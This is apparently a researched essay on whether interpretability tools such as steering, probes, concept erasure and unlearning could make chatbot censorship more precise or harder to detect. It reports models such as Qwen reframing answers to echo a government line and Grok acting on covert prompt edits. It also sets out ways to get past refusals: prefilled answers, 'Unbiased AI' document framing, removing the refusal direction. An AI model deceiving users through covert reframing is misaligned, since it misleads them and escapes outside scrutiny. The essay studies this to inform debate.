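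Steering damaged Llama 3.1 as well as Phi-3 Mini. Using a refusal feature raised Llama's refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered its mathematics score from 79% to 61%. O'Brien and colleagues proposed steering only when a separate classifier is uncertain about a prompt. That would protect most arithmetic questions, but a harmless question that triggered the steering could still get a worse answer, even if the model didn't refuse it.

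Later work suggests that researchers had partly been choosing the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched autoencoder features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites covering subjects such as history and politics, and then set the steering strength separately for each feature. On a standard test of adding a concept to a model's answers, autoencoder steering then performed almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning, but still worse than instructing the model to include the concept. They describe steering as controlled damage, which makes it less useful in commercial products.

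Their selection method also favours popular subjects, because it excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts. They suspect that autoencoders are more likely to learn features for common topics. If so, a censor might find an existing feature for politics or China but none for a particular massacre, and would then have to compute a direction from labelled prompts.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

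Jørgensen and Hansen were responding to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared a dozen or so ways of recognising concepts and adding them to a model's answers. It tested them on 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent.

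The overall grade is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1), or 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets zero overall. A method therefore can't do well by repeating the concept in every sentence while ignoring the question.

The table shows the average steering score and the ranking score for recognising the concept in a text.

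| Method | Adding a concept (0 to 2) | Recognising a concept (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model | 0.89 | 92.9 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | 0.62 to 0.74 | Not tested |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.54 | 93.8 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 94.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 | 69.5 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.10 | 94.0 |

The best directions for recognising a concept were poor at adding it. The probe's direction scored 94 out of 100 in the recognition test, which included texts that used a related word in another sense, but it was one of the worst for steering. A censor who had built an accurate probe therefore couldn't assume that its direction would also work for changing what the model writes about a subject.

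Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. The one method that came close to fine-tuning was a direction trained on labelled examples for both recognition and steering. On the smaller model it nearly matched a plain instruction, but on the larger one the instruction worked far better.

These scores are only indirect evidence about censorship, because making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe is a different task from making it refuse questions about the bridge. Refusal may be easier to trigger because developers have already trained models to refuse. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that the comparison favours instructions, since developers train models to follow them, but a censor would care only about which method worked.

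Lee and colleagues found the opposite in one test. When they tried to restrict models to a single subject, conditional steering worked better than an instruction for most subjects. This may be partly because the smaller models they used followed complicated rules poorly. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, instructions worked much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, so steering's advantage may shrink as models improve.

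Beaglehole and colleagues published a stronger steering method in *Science* in 2026. It replaces the subtraction of averages with a nonlinear model trained to predict from the activations whether a concept is present. The researchers then look for the direction in which a small change to the activations would affect the prediction most. They repeat this several times at each layer and add the resulting directions at every layer while the language model writes.

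The researchers used this method to steer models towards different human and programming languages, Shakespearean English and particular ratings in a product review. They also combined two concepts by adding their directions. Older methods based on contrasting examples failed on some of these concepts. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the four researchers, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't.

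That claim doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, who didn't test this method. It is also about how many concepts an operator can steer, but a censor needs to know how many unrelated answers will change. UC San Diego, where two of the researchers work, lists adapting the steering to specific inputs and applications as a next step. Blocking one subject would require that kind of adaptation.

### More precise than training, or only quicker to change?

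Lee and colleagues provide a rough comparison with ordinary safety training. On the same test prompts, Llama 2 refused 88.4% of the harmful ones and 3.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 3.1 refused 76.2% and 2.0%. The steered version of Qwen did about as well as either, refusing 90.7% and 2.2%. But the comparison favours steering, because Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from the same 45 categories of harm they used in the test, while the Llama developers may have used different definitions of harm.

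There is little reason to expect steering to separate subjects more precisely than fine-tuning does. Both methods can learn from labelled examples where the forbidden subject ends, but fine-tuning can adjust millions or billions of parameters to fit them, while conditional steering has only a direction, a layer and a threshold. Lee and colleagues found that extra examples soon stopped improving conditional steering's performance. Fine-tuning often benefits from more data, so a censor willing to collect many examples close to the boundary might get a more precise restriction that way.

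Conditional steering limits side effects because the user gets exactly the original model's answer whenever the gate stays closed. Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so training it to refuse questions about 1989 could also affect its answers on unrelated subjects, and an operator would have to test for such changes across all subjects. With a gate, only the prompts that open it are at risk, and the operator can count them. A text classifier placed in front of an unchanged model has the same advantage, but plain steering and autoencoder features that stay raised for every prompt do not.

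The case for steering is much stronger on speed and cost. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and that the search for the best threshold and layer takes up most of that time. Nobody has to retrain the model, even to adjust or remove the restriction later. García-Ferrero and colleagues needed more preparation, including thousands of prompts and a second model to judge the answers, but they didn't have to retrain anything either.

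A hidden instruction is even quicker, and in Wu and colleagues' tests it changed the answers more effectively. Steering would be worth the extra effort mainly if users kept finding ways around the instruction or the model applied it inconsistently.

None of these experiments directly compares fine-tuning with steering for a single political subject. To compare them, researchers could use the same labelled prompts about the killings of 1989 to fine-tune one copy of a model and steer another. They would adjust both copies to refuse the same share of new questions about the killings, then compare how often each refused questions about the protest of 1919, the Chinese army or travel to Beijing. They would also need to check the answers the copies did give, and test both copies on arithmetic.

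## Can a subject be erased from a model?

Probes and steering control access to information that remains in the model. That may be enough on a company's own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Erasure would solve this problem for a censor. If a model contains no information about what happened in 1989, no prompt can extract the facts, and the developer can publish the model's parameters without disclosing them. But keeping the subject available to users in another country would require a second model.

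### Removing one direction

The simplest kind of erasure deletes a direction from the activations. Where steering usually shifts every score by a chosen amount, erasure sets every score along the direction to zero:

h′ = h − (h · c)c

Here c is the direction of the banned subject, with length 1, and h · c is the score of the activation h along it.

Suppose a model represents the killings of 1989 along the direction (1, 0) and the student protest of 1919, a permitted subject, along (0.8, 0.6). The formula sets the first number of every activation to zero, so the signal for 1919 becomes (0, 0.6). Its score along its own direction falls from 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The share lost is the square of the cosine between the two directions, so the cosine of 0.8 here gives a loss of 64%, while a cosine of 0.06 would give a loss of only 0.4%.

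*LEACE* (2023) adapts this idea to real data. It finds the smallest change to the activations that removes their covariance with the subject, so that prompts about the subject have the same average activation as other prompts. A linear probe trained in the usual way then does no better than one that ignores the activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that cancelling a direction by steering is a special case of this method when the activations have an average of zero and a standard spread.

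*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that more complicated patterns can survive. Suppose half the prompts about the killings were at (3, 0), the other half at (−3, 0), and all other prompts at (0, 0). The prompts about the killings would already have the same average as the others, so the method would change nothing, but a curved boundary could still separate the two groups. The later blocks of a language model can also use such patterns.

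A newer method, SPLINCE, lets an engineer protect a chosen task while erasing a concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes this as an extra constraint on the edit. In our example, it could erase (1, 0) and keep 1919 at (0.8, 0.6). But an unrelated fact at (0, 1), which plain erasure would leave unchanged, would move to (1.33, 1), because the edit would have to reconstruct 1919 entirely from its component along (0, 1). Real models have thousands of dimensions, which makes such conflicts easier to avoid, but the censor would still need to know which neighbouring subjects to protect.

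*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports similar damage in image generators. Images of permitted concepts got worse when those concepts were correlated with the erased one, even though the erasure formula included a term to preserve them.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning usually means changing a model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with an unlearning method called RMU. To apply RMU, an engineer collects texts to forget and texts to retain, then trains the model further. This training pushes the activations for the texts to forget towards a random direction and keeps those for the texts to retain close to their original values.

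RMU alters whole activations, including parts the model may need for harmless biology. Other researchers have tried suppressing individual autoencoder features instead. An early attempt, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), found that switching off a feature had no noticeable effect. A small Gemma model with its natural selection feature set to zero still chose the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with over 99% probability. It settled on a wrong answer only when the researchers forced the feature down to about −20, a value the feature never takes by itself. Suppressing several features at once had side effects similar to RMU's or worse.

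In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) got better results by suppressing features only when enough of the prompt's tokens activated them. They tested Gemma 2 on 522 questions about hazardous biology that it had previously answered correctly and reliably. With this method it got 29.6% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 50% after RMU and 59.2% with the earlier autoencoder method. It still answered 99.3% of 305 general questions correctly, but those covered history, geography, computer science and ageing, so they show little about the effect on ordinary biology.

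*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoder features to detect the subject and make the model answer "I don't know". Both papers call their methods unlearning, but neither changes the model's parameters. The methods are closer to conditional steering, and someone who downloads the model can run it without them.

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) made the change permanent. They selected autoencoder features that were more active on texts about dangerous virology than on texts about general biology. They then fine-tuned the model to suppress these features on the virology texts while keeping its activations on the biology texts close to the original. The table compares CRISP's results on Llama 3.1 with those of RMU and of ELM, which trains a model to treat the subject like a harmless alternative.

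| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed about 86% of the model's above-chance score on hazardous biology and lowered its score on ordinary biology by less than three percentage points. That is quite precise for such closely related subjects. However, fluency, as rated by a language model, fell by more than a third on texts about biology, including harmless ones. The other methods did worse. When asked to continue a harmless sentence about viral replication, the ELM version wrote "blah blah blah. I'm not going to talk about that," and the RMU version produced a string of repeated words.

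The features also didn't always match their labels. One that Ashuach and colleagues' method selected in Gemma 2 had a label about flowers but also responded to texts about viral replication. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), a paper on image generators, explains that concepts that often occur together may share a feature. A feature for the killings of 1989 might also represent other protests, and suppressing it would then affect what the model writes about those too.

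### How much knowledge remains

Ashuach and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee complete removal. Tests of other unlearning methods suggest that much of the knowledge often remains.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) shows mathematically how a model can stop giving an answer that its activations still contain. The readout layer gives each token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the output. If a direction in the activations adds the same amount to every score, the activations can hold information along it without affecting what the model writes.

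To test whether information survives unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder for each layer to produce answers from the activations of models that had undergone it. They then tested the decoders on questions left out of the decoders' training. One question was when the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. Models treated with three existing unlearning methods all gave the wrong year, but decoders a few layers before the end produced the right one, 2005. The researchers found substantial leakage of this kind on three standard tests.

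Reading something from the activations doesn't always prove that the model remembers it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that probes could still recognise a category in a classification model retrained without examples of it. Features learned for other categories were apparently enough to distinguish it. A specific year is harder to reconstruct from general features, so the decoders provide stronger evidence. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) allows for this by comparing models after unlearning with retrained models, and finds that their activations often remain far from those of the retrained models.

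For a censor who publishes a model, it matters more whether users can restore the knowledge by training the model further. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this on news articles. For every existing method they tried, briefly retraining the model on a small part of the forgotten material restored much of the knowledge. They also developed a method that trains the model against their decoders, which resisted recovery better but was still far from permanent erasure. After the same retraining, its knowledge score was 19% lower than that of an earlier method designed to resist such recovery.

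### Leaving the subject out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided the problem by filtering the subject out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models scored at chance on one test of hazardous knowledge and showed no apparent loss in unrelated subjects.

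The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model to redirect its activations on dangerous texts. This protection wore off quickly, even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

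Developers can filter training data without understanding the model's internal features, and China's national standard already requires them to do so. A censor who wants lasting erasure has therefore gained little from interpretability so far. Internal editing does, however, offer a way to change a finished model without repeating its pretraining.

Filtering can also remove a lot of harmless text. For the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues also tried using a classifier to check the documents that the word list flagged. The share of documents removed fell from 9.4% to 5.0%, because the classifier judged almost half of the flagged documents acceptable. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so better classifiers could make it more precise with little extra computation.

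A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A chatbot that had never learned about the killings of 1989 could therefore describe them after finding an article online. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text used together.

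A censor might prefer to replace the facts with a false account. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar by adding deliberately false biology texts to the training data. This didn't suppress the hazardous knowledge much, and fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the texts, which a language model had rewritten one by one, didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs.

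### Technical secrets and famous events

Facts that appear often in the training data are harder to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) describes small models trained on invented biographies, some shown ten times as often as others. After a model was made to unlearn where people worked, it stopped answering most questions about both groups, but its accuracy at completing biographies remained about 20 percentage points higher for the frequently shown ones. Training the models to say "I don't know" removed almost nothing, since they could still complete at least 98% of the biographies.

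Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They compared common and rare facts from Wikipedia about capitals, authors and other subjects. The common facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. Even when the model stopped giving the common facts as answers, it could still identify them as true.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that unusual examples can also be hard to unlearn if the model has memorised them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text, found that facts added by fine-tuning disappeared much faster than those learned in pretraining. Tests that use invented facts added by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning look easier than it is.

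These studies don't test erasing a political event, so I am inferring the comparison with dangerous technical knowledge. The killings of 1989 appear in histories, biographies, novels and news reports in many languages. Editing a model to remove knowledge of them would probably be harder than removing a rarely described laboratory method, and could damage what it knows about Hong Kong's annual vigils or the careers of Chinese leaders. Cancelling a political direction in Qwen3-8B, for example, made it write about the wrong events. Filtering the training data would have a similar problem, because the developer would have to find passing mentions in documents about other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents.

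A historical event might in one respect be easier to erase than a dangerous procedure. If a developer removed every mention of the event, the model would have little to reconstruct it from. A capable model could perhaps work out parts of a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry or biology, but it couldn't deduce from general knowledge of China that soldiers killed protesters on a particular night.

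But users could restore knowledge of a famous event more easily. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge may be the difficulty of obtaining good training texts. They cite the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost over $200,000 to create. Accounts of 1989 are freely available in much of the world, so anyone able to fine-tune an open-weight model could collect them cheaply. A little-known abuse, such as the jailing of a village activist, would probably be easier to erase and harder to restore, because few documents describe it.

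## Would such censorship be harder to notice?

Most of the experiments so far measured censorship by counting refusals, which are the easiest form to notice. A user who gets a refusal knows the model is withholding something and can look elsewhere. Training, steering and hidden instructions can all produce reframed answers, which give no such warning.

### One question, two answers

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions. The model replied that the Chinese government "has always been committed to protecting and promoting" those traditions, and that Uyghurs can celebrate their festivals. In one of the researchers' prompts, a chatbot refuses to answer the same question, declining to provide anything false or potentially illegal and suggesting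 a more positive subject.

Someone who gets the refusal learns only that the subject is off limits, while someone who gets the answer about festivals may well be satisfied with it. To notice what is missing, that person would already have to know about the limits on using the Uyghur language in schools, which the same model described when the researchers prompted it differently.

Such censorship is also hard for software to detect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, checked models' descriptions of political images for typical refusal phrases. The check caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the answers that promoted the Chinese government's account. Even a combination of three automatic checks on wording and length missed 83.5% of those answers. For example, one model described a column of tanks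 on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade, a phrase that would not trigger an automatic check.

A chatbot's refusals are less visible than older kinds of censorship. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who asked the question sees a refusal.

### Do newer models reframe more?

Frank compared four of Alibaba's Qwen models on 16 Chinese-language prompts, two on each of eight sensitive subjects. Google's Gemini scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (follows the Chinese government's position throughout and denies established facts). The average score excludes refusals.

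| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score for state-approved framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose from 6% to 25% before dropping to zero, and the drop could be partly chance. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse, all four refusals would come from just one of them about 10% of the time. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock responses that Gemini labelled as similar to refusals. Counting those would raise its refusal rate from zero to 12.5%.

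The framing score started close to its maximum and depends on a single AI judge, Gemini. Nobody checked the perfect scores against human ratings, and in another of Frank's tests Gemini labeled answers evasive far more often than a human rater did. But Gemini wasn't giving everything a high score, since every model scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events. Human reviewers also classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese-language answers as propaganda. The evidence that Qwen models reframe is therefore fairly strong, but Frank's evidence that newer ones do it more is weak.

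Yang and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They gave nine open-weight models (seven of them Chinese) 200 images on political subjects, such as the photograph of a man facing a line of tanks in 1989. They also showed altered versions of some images and asked text questions that named the subject instead. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 21,708 answers was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the government's account. The table shows the results for four generations of Qwen, with 2,412 answers from each.

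| Model | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues describe this as a move from refusal to reframing, but that explains only part of the 28.2-percentage-point rise in reframing. Replacing all of the oldest model's refusals with reframed answers would account for only 9 of those points. The newer models may also recognise more of the images. As Yang and colleagues note when they compare images with text, a model can't reframe what a photograph shows if it doesn't recognise it.

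Four generations are also too few to establish a trend statistically. Four numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, so a steady rise or fall would occur by chance 8.3% of the time (2 in 24), which is above the usual 5% limit. The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different design.

Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 answers to check the AI judge, Claude. The majority of the experts agreed with 86% of Claude's reframing labels, but Claude found only 44% of the answers that the majority considered reframed. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table, although the experts often disagreed with one another about what counted as reframing.

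The results for questions without images are more relevant to ordinary chatbots. When Yang and colleagues named a subject in text and asked about it, the nine models reframed their answers 36.5% of the time and refused 25% of the time. Across the whole study, reframing was more common in Chinese (16.0%) than in English (5.9%).

Reframed answers may be easier for a wary reader to spot when they openly endorse the government's position, and the share that did so rose from 47% in the oldest Qwen model to 75% in the newest. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so it's unclear how many users would notice. Both studies used the models as their developers had published them, without adding steering, so a developer evidently doesn't need to control internal features to get a model that reframes.

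### What control over activations could add

A censor can already give a model different hidden instructions for different users, or fine-tune it, which leaves no written instruction to leak. Steering would offer both advantages and also let the censor adjust how strongly it affects the model.

| Method | Can it differ by user? | Can the operator adjust its strength? | Is there an instruction to leak? | Is it in the published parameters? |
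|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Yes | Only by rewording it | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Only with several versions of the model | Only with more training | No | Yes |
| Steering | Yes | Yes, by changing a number | No | No, unless the developer builds it in |

A weak restriction could be very hard to detect. Suppose a model gives an estimate of the number of dead in 80% of its answers about the killings of 1989, and steering lowers this to 60%. A tester would need about 80 answers from each model, steered and original, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If steering lowered the share only to 75%, the tester would need about 1,100 from each. The company might also never offer the original model to the public, so the tester would have nothing to compare the steered model with.

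If the restriction depended on the user, testers might not encounter it. A company could steer the answers it gives to people in one country, or to a list of journalists, and leave the model unchanged for everyone else. Two users who compared their answers might attribute the difference to chance, since the same chatbot often gives different answers to the same question.

García-Ferrero and colleagues showed in experiments that steering with adjustable strength works on an open-weight model, although strong steering also affected unrelated answers, which users might notice. An operator can switch steering on for a single request, so it would be technically simple to steer the answers to some users and not others. But it is conjecture that any company would use steering for political restrictions, or vary them by user.

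### How Grok's instructions came out

Hidden instructions, by contrast, have caused public embarrassment. In February 2025, users of the social network X found an instruction for xAI's chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that Grok had temporarily excluded such sources. He blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

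Another change caused a much more obvious problem that May. Grok began bringing up the claim that white South Africans face genocide in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply to a user who had asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok attributed its behavior to instructions from its creators. xAI later said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. By then, many of the replies had been deleted. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

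In the May incident, Grok promoted a claim rather than suppressing one, and users noticed because it raised the claim in answers about baseball. Steering can fail just as conspicuously, as when Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Grok's explanation was weak evidence because a chatbot can invent reasons for its behaviour, but xAI's statement confirmed that someone had changed the prompt.

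The February case is closer to what a censor would want to hide. Users could quote an instruction that named both men. If xAI had used steering to suppress the same criticism, users would have had no such instruction to find. Publishing the system prompts wouldn't have revealed the steering either, because a company can publish every instruction it gives a model and still alter the model's activations. Steering would leave evidence inside the company, including the code and the prompts used to compute the direction, but outsiders would probably learn of it only if an employee who worked on it told them.

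### Using the same access to expose censorship

Access to a model's internals can also help people uncover censorship. Casademunt and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with 90 questions about 12 subjects that are sensitive in China. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these subjects, to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They favoured questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely over ones it always refused, so the test mainly measures reframing.

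They asked the models each question ten times with each method. The table shows the share of facts that a model stated correctly more often than it contradicted.

| Method | What a tester needs | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Chat access | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest | Chat access | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| 16 truthful answers to other questions shown first | Chat access | 85.9% | 49.7% |
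| Writing the start of the model's answer | Control of the prompt format | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Completing a document outside the chat format | Control of the prompt format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | Parameters | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | Parameters | 77.3% | 73.2% |

A single ordinary answer from Qwen3-32B contained about 45% of the facts on average, while asking repeatedly produced 69% across ten answers. The examples and training texts were unrelated to the forbidden subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the models.

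In the document method, the researchers wrote a text in which a censored Chinese chatbot avoids the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. The model then continued the text. Showing the model truthful answers first helped, but so did ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness, which suggests that a long context weakens the model's training to censor.

On the larger model, steering and removing the refusal direction worked about as well as showing it 16 examples. On the smaller one, fine-tuning worked best by a wide margin. Fine-tuning requires access to the parameters but no understanding of internal features. So the results support giving outsiders access to models more clearly than they support using interpretability to draw out hidden facts.

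The simplest methods also worked on much larger models. With 16 examples, the share of facts from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 26% to 92%. The share from Qwen3.5-397B rose less, from 40% to 67%, although having it complete a document raised the share to 81%. The researchers didn't try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of detecting false answers without changing the model. The table shows each method's average accuracy on false answers and true answers, weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

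| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, judging the answer as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on the activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The researchers trained the probe on ordinary factual statements, each placed once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be false. None of the statements were about Chinese politics, yet the probe still detected many false answers on that subject. A tester could therefore use it to scan many answers with little compute. But on Qwen3-32B the probe also flagged 43% of the truthful answers, compared with 8% when the model judged them as another model's work. The researchers found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped draw out hidden facts, since most of the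 features they examined simply reflected words in the text.

These accuracy figures leave out answers that were hard to classify, so they may be too high for reframing that mixes true and misleading statements. A detector can also flag an answer as false without showing whether the developer intended the falsehood.

### Who can look inside

Outsiders can use all of these methods on an open-weight model. With a closed model, they see only the answers, so they can't run a probe or remove a direction. They can still ask a question many times, show the model examples first or ask it to judge an answer. However, a company that steered its chatbot's answers could also steer the chatbot's judgements of those answers.

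A company that steered a model's answers on its own servers could publish the parameters of the unsteered model, and outsiders could study them without finding the steering. Frank wanted to compare published Qwen models with the versions available online, but several of the online models returned too many errors. Frank considers this consistent with extra filtering, though the errors may have had ordinary technical causes.

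If a company has published its model, a tester can put the same questions to that model and to the company's service. If both run the same version with the same settings, a consistent difference suggests that the company has added something, but it doesn't show whether that is a filter, a hidden instruction or steering. With a fully closed model, the tester can only compare answers across users, countries, dates and rival chatbots. The Oversight Board's tests were all sent from Australia, so they would have missed a restriction that applied only to users in Turkey.

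## Would more precise tools mean more censorship or less?

A blunt restriction also blocks answers that the censor never meant to suppress. A more precise tool would spare many of these answers, so each restriction would do less damage. But that damage may be part of what keeps censors from restricting more. If a censor can block questions about one massacre without making a chatbot less useful to history students and tourists, the censor has less reason to leave other topics alone.

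More precise tools can increase censorship in some ways while reducing it in others, and the balance depends on how much the censor minds collateral damage. There is little direct evidence from chatbots, so most of what follows comes from research on internet censorship.

### An illustration with three subjects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a censor values banning three subjects at 10, 4 and 1, and that each ban also loses useful answers worth 5. The censor bans only the first subject, because only that ban is worth more than the answers it loses. If a better tool cuts the loss from each ban to 0.5, the censor bans all three. The total loss of useful answers falls from 5 to 1.5, while the number of banned subjects triples.

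This censor counts every lost answer in full. A ministry that doesn't depend on the chatbot's income might count only a tenth of the loss. It would then treat a loss of 5 as 0.5, so it would ban all three subjects even with the blunt tool.

| Useful answers lost per ban | Censor who counts the full loss | Censor who counts a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 ban, 5 lost | 3 bans, 15 lost |
| 3 | 2 bans, 6 lost | 3 bans, 9 lost |
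| 0.5 | 3 bans, 1.5 lost | 3 bans, 1.5 lost |

Under the ministry, a better tool only helps users, because the bans stay the same and the lost answers fall from 15 to 1.5. Under the more careful censor, a modest improvement leads to more bans and more lost answers. When the number of answers lost per ban falls from 5 to 3, the censor adds a second ban, and the total rises from 5 to 6.

Users also lose the banned subjects themselves, which the table leaves out. If each banned subject is worth u to them, the careful censor's users lose 5 + u with the bluntest tool and 1.5 + 3u with the most precise one. They are worse off with the precise tool if u is above 1.75. Someone who uses a chatbot for code and recipes would probably prefer the precise tool, and a historian probably wouldn't.

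### What it costs to block a popular service

The idea that collateral damage restrains censors predates chatbots. Zuckerman (2008), in *The Cute Cat Theory Talk at ETech*, argued that activists benefit from using the same websites as people looking at pictures of cats. Tunisia had blocked two activists' personal blogs for years. When a video about the president's plane appeared on DailyMotion, the government blocked the whole site. Tunisians with no interest in politics lost their entertainment, found out that their government feared something on the site, and had a reason to learn how to get around the block. Bahrain blocked Google Maps after an activist used it to show how much land the royal palaces occupied, but soon gave up.

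Waging Nonviolence's *The political costs of clamping down on the internet* (2011) compares this with the "dictator's dilemma". Christopher Kedzie uses that term for the choice between open communications, which help the economy, and closed ones, which keep out dangerous ideas.

Zuckerman also described how China avoided the problem. Chinese companies offered their own video, photo and blogging services with built-in censorship, which let people share cat pictures while keeping out political content.

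A chatbot with restrictions in its parameters is more like those Chinese services than like a blocked DailyMotion, because its users still get help with homework and lose only some answers. Zuckerman's argument therefore applies fully only when a government blocks a whole chatbot. Within a chatbot, being refused an answer to a harmless question is the equivalent of losing cat pictures. When García-Ferrero and colleagues steered a model towards refusing nearly all political questions, it also refused most general ones, which would annoy plenty of people who don't care about politics. A more precise tool would remove that annoyance and so some of the pressure on the censor.

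Wikipedia's complete switch to HTTPS in June 2015 comes close to an experiment on the precision of censorship. HTTPS encrypts web traffic and hides which page of a site someone is reading, so the switch made it much harder for governments to block single articles. CircleID's *Governments Changing Censorship Tactics as More Websites Adopt HTTPS* (2017) quotes a Harvard study that calls the result "an all-or-nothing choice".

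*Analyzing Accessibility of Wikipedia Projects Around the World* (Clark, Faris and Heacock Jones, 2017) found less censorship of Wikipedia in June 2016 than before the switch. That fits the idea that governments censor less when they can't do it precisely. But Clark gave several reasons for the changes, according to Harvard Magazine's *Wikipedia’s Fight Against Censorship*. The study also found that China was probably still censoring the Chinese-language edition.

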